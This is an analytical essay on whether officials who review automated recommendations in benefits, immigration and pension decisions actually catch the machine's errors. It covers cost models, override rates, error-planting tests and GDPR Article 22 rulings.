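The invented pension office produces 480 wrong recalculations a month. If officers catch 20% of errors in a five-minute review and 80% in a 25-minute one, 384 errors pass with the present ten officers and 96 pass with 50, so the longer review catches another 288. If an officer costs 5,000 a month, the 40 extra officers cost 200,000, or about 694 for each extra error caught. The catch rates are assumptions, and experiments on real reviewers may support quite different ones.

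The same result comes from a shorter formula, in which the number of cases cancels out:

cost per extra error caught = extra minutes per case × cost of a minute ÷ (error rate × gain in catch rate)

A minute of an officer's time costs about 0.83, so 20 extra minutes cost 16.67 per case. With an error rate of 0.04 and a gain of 0.6 in the catch rate, the extra time catches 0.024 more errors per case. Dividing 16.67 by 0.024 again gives a cost of 694 per additional error caught. The cost per error would be the same in an office ten times the size with the same rates.

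The assumptions matter a great deal, as changing them one at a time shows.

| Assumption (all figures invented) | Extra errors caught a month | Extra cost a month | Cost per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 288 | 200,000 | 694 |
| The machine errs in 1% of cases | 72 | 200,000 | 2,778 |
| The machine errs in 10% of cases | 720 | 200,000 | 278 |
| Officers already catch 50% in 5 minutes | 144 | 200,000 | 1,389 |
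| Officers catch only 40% in 25 minutes | 96 | 200,000 | 2,083 |
| A review that catches 80% takes 15 minutes | 288 | 100,000 | 347 |

If the machine errs in only 1% of cases, reviewing every case in full is expensive, and the office might do better to review only some cases or spend the money on the software. Extra time is also poor value for money if officers defer to the machine however long they have, as in the row where they catch only 40% of errors. It may be easier to halve the cost by making reviews quicker, for example by putting the evidence beside the recommendation, than to hire 40 people.

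Whether it is worth spending 694 to catch an error depends on how much the error costs the pensioner. An error of 50 a month adds up to 1,200 over two years. The calculation also treats every error as separate, but an officer's correction is worth far more than 694 if it exposes a faulty rule that has affected 200 other pensions.

### Why agencies underfund review anyway

The benefits of a longer review mostly don't appear in the accounts of the agency that pays for it. Suppose each error in the pension office is worth 1,200, and half the errors underpay pensioners while half overpay them. The 40 extra officers would catch 144 of each kind. Stopping the overpayments would save the office 172,800, and correcting the underpayments would cost it the same. Its spending on pensions would not change, but its wage bill would rise by 200,000 a month. A finance director who looks only at the office's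 own budget would reject the proposal, even though it would correct 345,600 in payments.

Savings from software are easy to calculate. An agency can multiply the minutes saved per case by the number of cases and report the total in staff hours, as the Department for Work and Pensions did with the 42,500 hours it attributes to its medical matching tool. But nobody can report the errors that officers missed without first looking for them. Sometimes the expected saving is set in advance, as with the savings target for Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised automated debts against benefit recipients.

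Managers also have to worry about the backlog. If the ten pension officers gave every case 25 minutes, they would finish 2,400 a month and leave 9,600. After a year 115,200 pensioners would be waiting, and their complaints would reach ministers and newspapers. If the officers keep to their current pace, they miss 384 errors a month, which mostly come to light when a pensioner complains. Slow decisions harm people too, so a manager who chooses speed isn't necessarily being cynical. But that choice looks better than it is if the office tracks its backlog and not its errors.

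The claimant bears most of the burden of a wrong refusal, including lost income and the work of appealing. If the claimant gives up, the agency spends nothing more on the case. When people go to court, as in Canada's backlog of immigration cases, the state pays some of the cost, but usually not from the agency's budget.

### Food assistance: charging states for errors

One obvious remedy is to make agencies pay for their mistakes, and the United States is about to try this on a large scale. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps) paid out $95.8 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. States decide who gets the money, but until now the federal government has funded all of it, so a state lost little by paying the wrong amount. From October 2027, a law passed in July 2025 will require states with a payment error rate of 6% or more to fund 5, 10 or 15% of their benefits.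 States with the very highest rates will be temporarily exempt. Based on their 2025 rates, 35 states may have to pay, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026).

The case for the charge is reasonable. The think tank AEI, which defends it, points out that the national error rate was 10.62% in 2025, against an average of 6.6% in the three years before the pandemic. The charge gives states that fail to improve a financial reason to pay for checking, which the invented pension office lacked.

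The error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the total benefits paid, excluding mistakes of $58 a month or less if the household is eligible. As The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, notes, a family that a state wrongly refuses receives no payment and so never enters the calculation. When a caseworker has a doubtful application, only a wrong approval adds to the state's errors, and it adds the whole benefit.

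*Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) shows that enrolling a household lowers a state's error rate if the expected error, as a share of that household's benefit, is below the state's current rate. States therefore have a reason to refuse some households, but not all. In a state with a 10% error rate, enrolling a household on $300 a month lowers the rate if its expected error is $15 (5%), but raises it if irregular wages bring the expected error to $60 (20%). The formula also penalises underpaying a household more than overpaying it by the same amount, because an overpayment adds to the total benefits by which the errors are divided. The people at risk of being refused are eligible applicants whose circumstances are hard to verify, and their cases also take the longest to review.

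The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026. Corinth compared states with stronger and weaker incentives to cut errors in the first years of the scheme and found no sign that the number fell further where the incentive was stronger. This counts against the idea that penalties are driving people off the programme. But a comparison between states can't detect an effect they all share, and the total number of households doesn't distinguish those wrongly refused from those that no longer qualify.

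Arizona has had the steepest fall, nearly 47% of participants in the months after the law passed. State officials say this is because they quickly adopted the law's changes, including new work requirements. ProPublica reports, based on interviews, that cuts at the agency and the state's efforts to comply also contributed, and that eligible people had been refused. The agency had lost about 40% of its eligibility specialists since July 2024. The state faced a possible penalty of $195.4 million and later found $7.5 million for the agency, most of which went to hiring more than 100 workers and to overtime. So a penalty can lead a state to pay for reviewers. But the same law makes reviewers more expensive for states by raising their share of administrative costs from 50% to 75%, an increase of half.

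Several states are also buying software. Michigan uses an AI tool to read SNAP cases before it pays them because staff can check only a relatively small number by hand, an official explained in States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The tool read 17,500 cases in three months. It flags discrepancies, and staff remain responsible for all decisions. Michigan has not disclosed how often the flags are wrong, according to Suzanne Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Each false flag takes time a specialist could have spent on another case.

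The tool's benefits are uncertain. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the tool found more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 readings, or about $100 per reading. Blake gives the same sum for all 17,500 readings, which would be under $9 each. At an assumed staff cost of $50 an hour, a 25-minute human check costs about $21, so having a person check every case the tool reads would pay for itself if the first figure is right but lose money if the second is.

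Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that gives potential errors a risk score so that workers can check the most likely ones first. The supplier says the system helped workers find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months, and the state says it has not led to wrongful refusals or delays. The federal formula counts those overpayments but not wrongful refusals. To find wrongful refusals, a state would also have to check a sample of the people it refused, which would not improve its main error rate.

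### What happens to the time that software saves

Agencies can reasonably answer worries about minutes per case by pointing out that if software clears the routine work, a low average is weak evidence of how much time hard cases get.

Croydon's visa benchmarks support this. For the visit applications the office decided in January and February 2017, they imply an average of just under ten minutes each. Red applications made up 27% of these and would have taken 47% of the officers' time. Without the colours, an officer who divided the same total time equally would have spent about seven minutes less on each Red application. According to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of overstayers*, the Home Office now uses a different tool to route visa applications by complexity, and inspectors agreed that it contributes to efficiency.

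There is also some evidence that officials override a default more often when resources are less scarce. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official who can make only a limited number of overrides. The official should use one when it would do more good in the present case than it could be expected to do if saved for a later one. Even an official who follows this rule perfectly will therefore leave some worthwhile corrections unmade. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, caseworkers moved more people into a scarce type of housing against the usual rule when places had recently come free. They also overrode the rule more on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that. This is only indirect evidence about officers who are short of time, because the scarce resource was housing and the researchers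 inferred the usual rule from past decisions.

In the pension office example, the model selects 3,000 of the 12,000 recalculations for individual review, and these include 300 of the 480 errors. The ten officers then have 20 minutes for each selected case. If the catch rate rises in a straight line between the two assumed values, it is 65% at 20 minutes, so the officers catch 195 errors. They caught 96 when they spent five minutes on every case. The office now catches about twice as many errors with the same staff, even though officers sign the other 9,000 cases unread.

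Two things could undo all or nearly all of this gain. If the model picks no better than chance, the 3,000 cases it selects contain only 120 errors, and the officers catch 78, fewer than the 96 they caught before. If the office instead keeps the good model but cuts its staff to five, each selected case would get ten minutes, the catch rate would be 35%, and the officers would catch 105 errors. Management could then truthfully say that quality had not suffered, although nearly all the benefit would have gone to reducing wage costs.

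The British visa service took part of its saving as lower costs. Its business plan said that the streaming tool would support "transformation and cost-reduction". The service trained some assistants, a grade below the usual officers, to decide the lowest-risk (Green) applications, and gave them less training on some parts of the work. This may be a sensible use of staff if the ratings are right, but these assistants are also the least equipped to spot a wrong Green rating. In American benefits, new work may absorb the savings. SNAP and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, will have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks next year. A policy analyst quoted in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) says that some of those time-consuming tasks are going to AI instead of government workers.

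In 2024 the Home Office measured how much time two AI tools saved in asylum decisions. One summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can be 50 pages or longer, and the other searches policy documents about the claimant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that decision-makers with summaries took 23 minutes less (32%) to review a transcript than a comparison group, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. The search tool saved another 37 minutes per case. Staff logged their own times, and the pilots were small.

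Quality checks found similar results with and without the summaries, but the test was easier than real use would be. Before the pilot, technical specialists read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so decision-makers never had to spot a faulty one. In real use, someone would have to find the faulty summaries by comparing each summary with its transcript, and the pilot's summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. If that comparison takes 23 minutes a case, it cancels the time saved. The Home Office did not subtract the specialists' time from the saving.

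In a parliamentary answer, *Asylum* (2026), the Home Office minister Alex Norris said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, the 23 minutes saved must come mainly from not rereading the transcript later, which is plausible because users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. If they don't, the time comes from reading less of the interview, and they miss whatever the summary leaves out. Times that staff log themselves cannot show which happened.

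The Home Office also did not report how staff used the time they saved. The search tool went into full use in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*. The same group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* reports that the department has introduced time targets to speed up applications, which suggests that at least some of the saved time is meant for making more decisions.

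In August and September 2025 a Home Office team checked 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision, according to EIN's account of a later inspection. The sample was small, and nobody has shown that AI contributed. The search tool was in general use at the time, but the summary tool was not yet. Still, the result suggests that asylum staff needed more time on the evidence or better support in using it. The Home Office could show whether staff now get more time by publishing how long decision-makers spend, on average, on each claim and on the transcript itself, before and after April 2026.

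## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The calculations for the pension office assumed that officers catch 20% of the machine's errors in five minutes and 80% in 25. Measuring the actual catch rate requires a test in which somebody knows which outputs were wrong. Researchers have run several such tests, but the results vary too much for one office to safely rely on another's figure.

### Benefits caseworkers and wrong suggestions

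*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a benefits office. It tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps (SNAP) and other benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether an elderly client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers had fixed in advance which suggestions were wrong. The chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% depending on the group, so the findings don't depend on how good chatbots were in 2025.

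On average, caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly alone and 70% with a chatbot's suggestions, but wrong suggestions made them much less accurate. On the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone were right 38% of the time, and those who saw the wrong suggestion were right just under 19% of the time. On the easy questions, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, although that figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

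Caseworkers without a chatbot also got 62% of the same questions wrong, so the 19% shouldn't be read as a catch rate, and the chatbot can't be blamed for all the remaining errors. Many caseworkers didn't know the rule, and people can't reliably catch an error in a rule they don't know. *From Text to Trust* (2025) accounts for this by calculating how often people who never saw the AI's advice would have agreed with it when it was wrong. An agency that skips this comparison can't tell deference from ignorance, and may teach its staff to be sceptical when they need to learn the rules.

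The caseworkers also couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is practically nothing. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their agreement did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality. They also turned down good advice. When the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

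In Los Angeles, years of experience were only weakly linked to accuracy, though some of the social workers in *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) worried that junior colleagues would fail to recognise poor output.

These caseworkers advise applicants and do not sign decisions, and no real client depended on their answers. About 37% of them failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions carefully. The researchers also asked them not to use Google or other tools, so a caseworker who doubted a suggestion could not look up the rule. They probably caught fewer errors than they would have in an office with the manual at hand, though an official with three minutes for a file might not open it.

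### A scoring fault in Allegheny County

Workers did better in one case where they had their own evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates each report's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

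The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong information into some of the scores, often a zero in place of the recorded value. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

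The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's history. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarizes the research, stresses that they could find the correct information in the county's data systems even when the tool had miscalculated it. They also sent some low-scoring reports for investigation because of what they knew from other sources.

This evidence comes from real cases, and nobody changed their behaviour for the researchers, because nobody yet knew there was anything to study. Its limits are that most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones and that the fault did not affect cases at random. The results also do not show that workers noticed the errors. A worker who decides mainly from the call will disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones, even without suspecting the score. That is just as good for the family, but it requires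 a source of information other than the machine, which a pension officer who sees only the finished calculation does not have.

### Overriding the wrong outputs

Overruling the machine helps only if the reviewer overrules the right outputs. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

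These judges did not rubber-stamp the algorithm's recommendations. They overrode 12% of those to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They also had information that the algorithm did not use, including details of the charge and the defendant's mental health. They would easily pass Wagner's test of regular disagreement with the machine, yet most of their disagreement did not improve the decisions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* adds that oversight can introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair.

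*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined a different kind of error, in which the advice itself discriminates. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose which applicant to hire or lend to in 12 pairs. One group decided alone, another got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI was advising them.

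Participants followed neither AI very closely. Even when an AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The researchers call this reluctance to follow the AI algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

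The discriminatory advice still changed the outcome. Participants without an AI somewhat favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men and also disfavoured Italian applicants. Small effects added up over thousands of choices, though no single choice looked like a mistake that a reviewer should have caught. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems fair, though hiring in an experiment differs from deciding a benefit claim.

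Earlier Dutch experiments, published in 2023, also found no automation bias. Participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, which leaves open whether they deferred too much to both. In a second experiment, participants were readier to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, but that experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful. Where the pattern does exist, officials may correct errors against some claimants and let the same errors through against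 others, and an office's average catch rate will not show the difference.

### Explanations written by AI

An official who signs a drafted refusal is checking its reasoning as well as its conclusion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw an explanation written by a language model. The explanations changed how much people relied on the AI but did not make their decisions more accurate. People relied more on correct predictions than on wrong ones, and this difference was especially clear among those who saw only the prediction.

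The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower, although response times varied widely. An agency that saw its officials spending longer on each drafted decision might mistake the extra reading time for closer scrutiny.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the tasks they used. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in an aircraft system, where a right answer exists and a person could find it. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly used predictions about what people will do, where even the best forecaster is often wrong. Bail and hiring decisions involve predictions of this kind. A pension recalculation has a right answer, as do the questions about SNAP, so the Los Angeles results are a better guide to a pension office than the bail results.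 The bail results are more relevant to risk scores, such as a prediction that a visa applicant will overstay.

The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithmic recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges were not just responding to better information. Albright's results are consistent with judges using the recommendation as protection, because a judge is blamed less for a mistake if an official tool recommended the decision.

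This is a different explanation from automation bias. An official may see that the output is doubtful and sign it anyway because signing is safer. Older research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that holding people accountable reduced automation bias. But the effect presumably depends on whether officials have to answer for wrong decisions, which gives them a reason to check the machine, or only for departing from its output, which gives them a reason to agree.

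Time pressure is important, but there is little evidence on how it affects reviewers. The same older research suggests that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance. But neither the Los Angeles experiment nor the Joint Research Centre's varied how long people had, so they can't confirm that a pension officer with 25 minutes would catch four times as many errors as one with five.

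### Poland: clerks who rarely said no

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The software already held eight facts about each person, such as age and gender, and the clerk entered answers to another 16 questions during an interview. A hidden formula scored the answers and assigned a profile based on the score. About two-thirds of people went into the second profile, which offered the widest choice of help. About 30% went into the third, for people with the most serious difficulties, and in practice job centres had little to offer them.

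Polish clerks could accept or change a profile, but had to give reasons only if they changed it, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, according to early statistics, clerks overrode the result in just under 1% of cases. They rarely did so mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. Later research put the share of corrected profiles below 4%.

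In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so faith in the software does not explain why clerks were reluctant to override it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to investigate this reluctance among clerks who were critical of the algorithm. They found that it depended on context, including policy and how each office worked. Clerks also got round the algorithm without openly correcting it, some by using the answers they entered to influence the profile.

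A clerk who uses a workaround of this kind is rejecting the profile, but the system records agreement. The figure of under 1% therefore doesn't separate clerks who never considered the profile from clerks who disliked it and changed the answers. The second group didn't necessarily get better results, because a clerk could enter a misleading answer either to help someone or to get a difficult person out of the way. AlgorithmWatch found large differences between offices. In many areas the computer's result in effect settled the decision, in others it was one part of a broader assessment, and sometimes clerks adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected.

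Poland also had no error rate to compare with the overrides. Under the law, help was supposed to fit the person's needs, but the ministry had tuned the formula to produce groups of a chosen size, at first 20%, 60% and 20%. It did not try to estimate anyone's chances of finding work. A profile could therefore follow the formula exactly and still be wrong for the person. The national audit office found that the system was ineffective and could discriminate, and said that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. These findings suggest that more than 1 case in 100 needed correcting, but they don't provide enough information to calculate the share of errors that clerks caught.

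### What an override rate leaves open

An override rate mixes up two things that an auditor needs to know separately, how often the machine is wrong and how often officials notice. It also includes the mistaken overrides, in which an official rejects a correct output:

override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + (share of outputs that are correct × mistaken override rate)

Suppose the officers in the invented pension office override 96 of the 12,000 recalculations in a month, or 0.8%. Very different offices could have the same override rate.

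| Invented office | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% errors, 20% caught | 480 | 96 | 96 | 384 |
| 1% errors, 80% caught | 120 | 96 | 96 | 24 |
| 4% errors, 8% caught, 0.5% of correct outputs rejected | 480 | 96 | 38 | 442 |

The first two rows assume no mistaken overrides. The second office has a good machine and careful officers, while the first lets through 16 times as many errors. In the third, most overrides replace a correct pension with a wrong one. All three offices could publish the same 0.8% override rate, and critics could call any of them a rubber stamp. The share of British tagging reviews that ended monitoring, 0.9%, is just as hard to interpret.

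Workarounds distort the figure in the other direction. If officers in the first office also corrected the earnings data in 150 cases and ran the calculation again, the log would list those cases as approvals, even though the officers would have caught 246 of the 480 errors, or 51%.

Once the office knows the error rate from another source, it can use the override rate to work out the highest possible catch rate. If 4% of 12,000 cases contain errors and officers make 96 overrides and use no workarounds, they have caught at most 20% of the errors. A sudden change in the override rate is also worth investigating. If it falls from 3% to 0.8% in a month when neither the software nor the mix of cases has changed, the officers have probably changed how they work.

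### Deciding a sample again

The most direct way to find missed errors is to decide some of the cases again. An auditor picks approved cases at random and gives them to experienced officers, who see the original evidence but neither the machine's output nor the first officer's decision. The sample has to be random because complaints and appeals reveal only the errors that someone noticed and pursued.

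The pension office could distinguish between the two possibilities that looked identical by re-deciding 400 of its 11,904 approvals. If the machine errs in 4% of cases and officers catch 20% of the errors, about 13 of the 400 should be wrong. If it errs in 1% and they catch 80%, only about one should be.

If 13 of the 400 approvals in the sample were wrong, there would be about 387 wrong approvals overall. Officers caught another 96 errors, so their catch rate would be about 20% of the 483 total. Allowing for sampling error, the 95% interval is roughly 13% to 30%. If the sample contained only one wrong approval, the interval would be much wider, from 37% to 95%. Re-deciding a sample is therefore better for exposing an office that misses many errors than for measuring the catch rate of a careful one.

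At 25 minutes each, 400 cases take 10,000 minutes, a sixth of the officers' time for the month. The office could also re-decide all 96 overrides in another 2,400 minutes to find out how many were mistaken. The bail results suggest that this would be worth the time.

The second officers make mistakes too. If they wrongly disagree with 2% of correct approvals, they will report about eight errors that don't exist, which hardly changes the result for the first office but makes the second office look far worse than it is. A third officer should therefore settle every disagreement. Some cases also have more than one defensible answer, particularly where the law requires a judgement, such as about what an unemployed person needs. If the earnings record is wrong, two officers who read the same record will agree on the wrong pension.

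### Planting errors

An office can directly measure what share of errors its officers catch by giving them cases with known errors. The Home Office did the opposite in its asylum pilot, removing faulty summaries in advance. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, argued for making tests of human oversight compulsory.

The pension office could run the test as follows.

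1. Take old cases in which experienced officers agree on the correct pension.
2. Replace the correct output with a wrong one of a kind that the machine really produces.
3. Put the cases in the ordinary queue, spread across officers and over the whole month.
4. Stop every planted case before it can change anyone's pension, whether or not the officer catches the error.
5. Count the planted errors that officers corrected or rejected.

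Suppose the office plants 100 errors and its officers catch 20. The estimated catch rate is 20%, but another 100 errors might have given 16 or 25. One common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of planted errors (100), p is the share caught (0.2) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is (0.219 ± 0.081) ÷ 1.038, or about 13% to 29%. If the office repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true catch rate.

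A catch rate of 80% lies far outside the interval, so the 96 overrides cannot have come from careful officers checking a machine that errs in 1% of cases. Dividing the 0.8% override rate by the catch rate gives the machine's error rate, which is 4% at the central estimate and between 2.8% and 6% across the interval. This means between about 240 and 620 errors a month are getting through. These estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that officers make no mistaken overrides.

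Smaller tests are much less informative.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6% to 51% |
| 25 | 5 | 9% to 39% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% |

If ten officers share the 100 errors equally, each gets ten, and a result of two out of ten is weak evidence about any one officer. The test can be used to assess the office but should not decide anybody's appraisal. The interval for the office may also be a little too narrow, because the formula treats every planted error as equally likely to be caught, when some officers are more careful than others.

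The test takes less than 1% of the officers' time, since a hundred extra cases at five minutes each add up to 500 minutes, although preparing believable cases takes longer. It also keeps errors rare, as they are in real work. In a training exercise where half the cases were wrong, officers would know to look for errors, and the results would probably overstate how many they normally catch.

The result of the test depends most on which errors the auditor plants. Any officer will notice a pension ten times too high, but few will notice that the software has left out one year of contributions from 1987. If most of the planted errors are obvious, the catch rate will overstate how well officers catch real ones. The auditor can also plant only the kinds of error that somebody already knows about, whereas re-deciding a random sample can turn up kinds that nobody expected. If an office catches 80%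 of planted errors but has 13 wrong approvals in a sample of 400, the planted errors were probably too easy to spot.

To find out why officers miss errors, the office can also give some of them the same cases without the machine's output and ask them to work out the pension. If officers get most cases right on their own but approve the wrong output when they see it, seeing the output is causing the mistakes. If they get most cases wrong on their own, the problem is their knowledge or the evidence they have, as it partly was in Los Angeles.

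### Reading the time records

Case systems usually record when an official opens a file, which documents they view and when they sign. These records are the easiest evidence to collect because they cover every case and require no extra work from officials.

Logs of which records officials open are most useful for showing what an official cannot have checked. Suppose some errors in the pension office are visible only in the earnings record, and officers open that record in 30% of cases. Apart from lucky guesses, they can catch at most 30% of those errors, unless they open the record more often in cases that contain one. An auditor can work out this limit from the logs without planting test errors.

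Long review times prove much less than short ones. A file may stay open while the officer is at lunch, and an officer can read every document with the machine's answer already in mind. In Los Angeles, the median time per question was 37 seconds with a chatbot and 38 without, so people who followed wrong suggestions were not obviously rushing, and their errors would not have shown up in the time records.

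Auditors should look at the spread of review times, because an average of five minutes can include many cases that officers signed within seconds. Planting errors among such cases would show whether officers had chosen the right ones to sign quickly.

### Reviewers who know about the test

People behave differently when they think someone is watching. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on an AI's recommendations when others could see how much they used it. Randomly overruling 14% of the recommendations they accepted would have produced the same drop. Officers who expect planted errors may likewise reject more outputs for a month and then go back to their usual habits.

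When officers know about a test, a poor result is therefore more reliable than a good one. If they catch only 20% of errors when they know they are being tested, they are unlikely to do better on an ordinary day. If they catch 80%, the office should check whether they also rejected more correct outputs than usual, and whether they spent longer on each case than in other months. Either would suggest that the result does not reflect their normal work.

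Complete secrecy might avoid this, but staff who discovered it could reasonably feel that management had set a trap, and in Poland staff already went along with the computer partly because they feared their supervisors. A reasonable compromise is to tell officers that the office plants errors all year round, but not when or where. The warning then becomes part of normal working conditions, and any extra care it produces also benefits real claimants.

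Software faults discovered later can show how well reviewers catch errors in a test nobody could have prepared for. If the pension office discovers that a defective rule miscalculated 200 pensions, it can count how many of them officers had already corrected. If officers had corrected 30, they caught 15% of that kind of error under ordinary conditions. Allegheny County's scoring fault allowed much the same check, but only because the county was open about the fault and researchers could reconstruct the correct scores. An office that overwrites the old outputs when it repairs the software loses this evidence.

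## Applying the legal tests for human involvement

A pension office can plant errors and find that its reviewers catch only 20% of the machine's mistakes, but no data protection law sets a minimum catch rate. The legal tests concern who carried out the review, what they considered and whether they could change the result. If the office's reviews fail these tests, its decisions count as solely automated, even if an official signed every one. The office then has extra duties, and the decisions are sometimes unlawful.

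### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. A pension or immigration agency will usually need a law, because it has no contract with the people it decides about and they are seldom free to refuse consent.

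The EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" that would let an agency escape Article 22 by having someone click a button. Under their joint guidelines, last revised in February 2018 and quoted in the Spanish regulator AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". Its oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

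Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles without influencing the result, but not if a person reviews a recommendation and takes other factors into account. Many reviewers fall between these two examples, such as an officer who looks only at the recommendation but rejects one now and then.

### Uber and SCHUFA

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's argument that a specialist team had examined the cases. The appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not properly explained their qualifications, and none of them had talked to the drivers in person.

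Uber lost on this point because it lacked evidence, so the ruling matters to any agency that relies on its officials' signatures. A pension office in the same position would have to prove that its officers did more than sign, for example with time records or the results of deciding a sample of cases again.

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when a lender relies on another company's score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the result properly, because SCHUFA had not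 refused the loan and the bank did not know how the score worked.

After SCHUFA, having a person at the end of the process does not necessarily take a case outside Article 22, because the decision may already have happened by then. It isn't clear how far this extends to government, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a benefits agency often produces a score and acts on it itself. The court also did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly", and an approval rate cannot settle either that legal question or the factual one.

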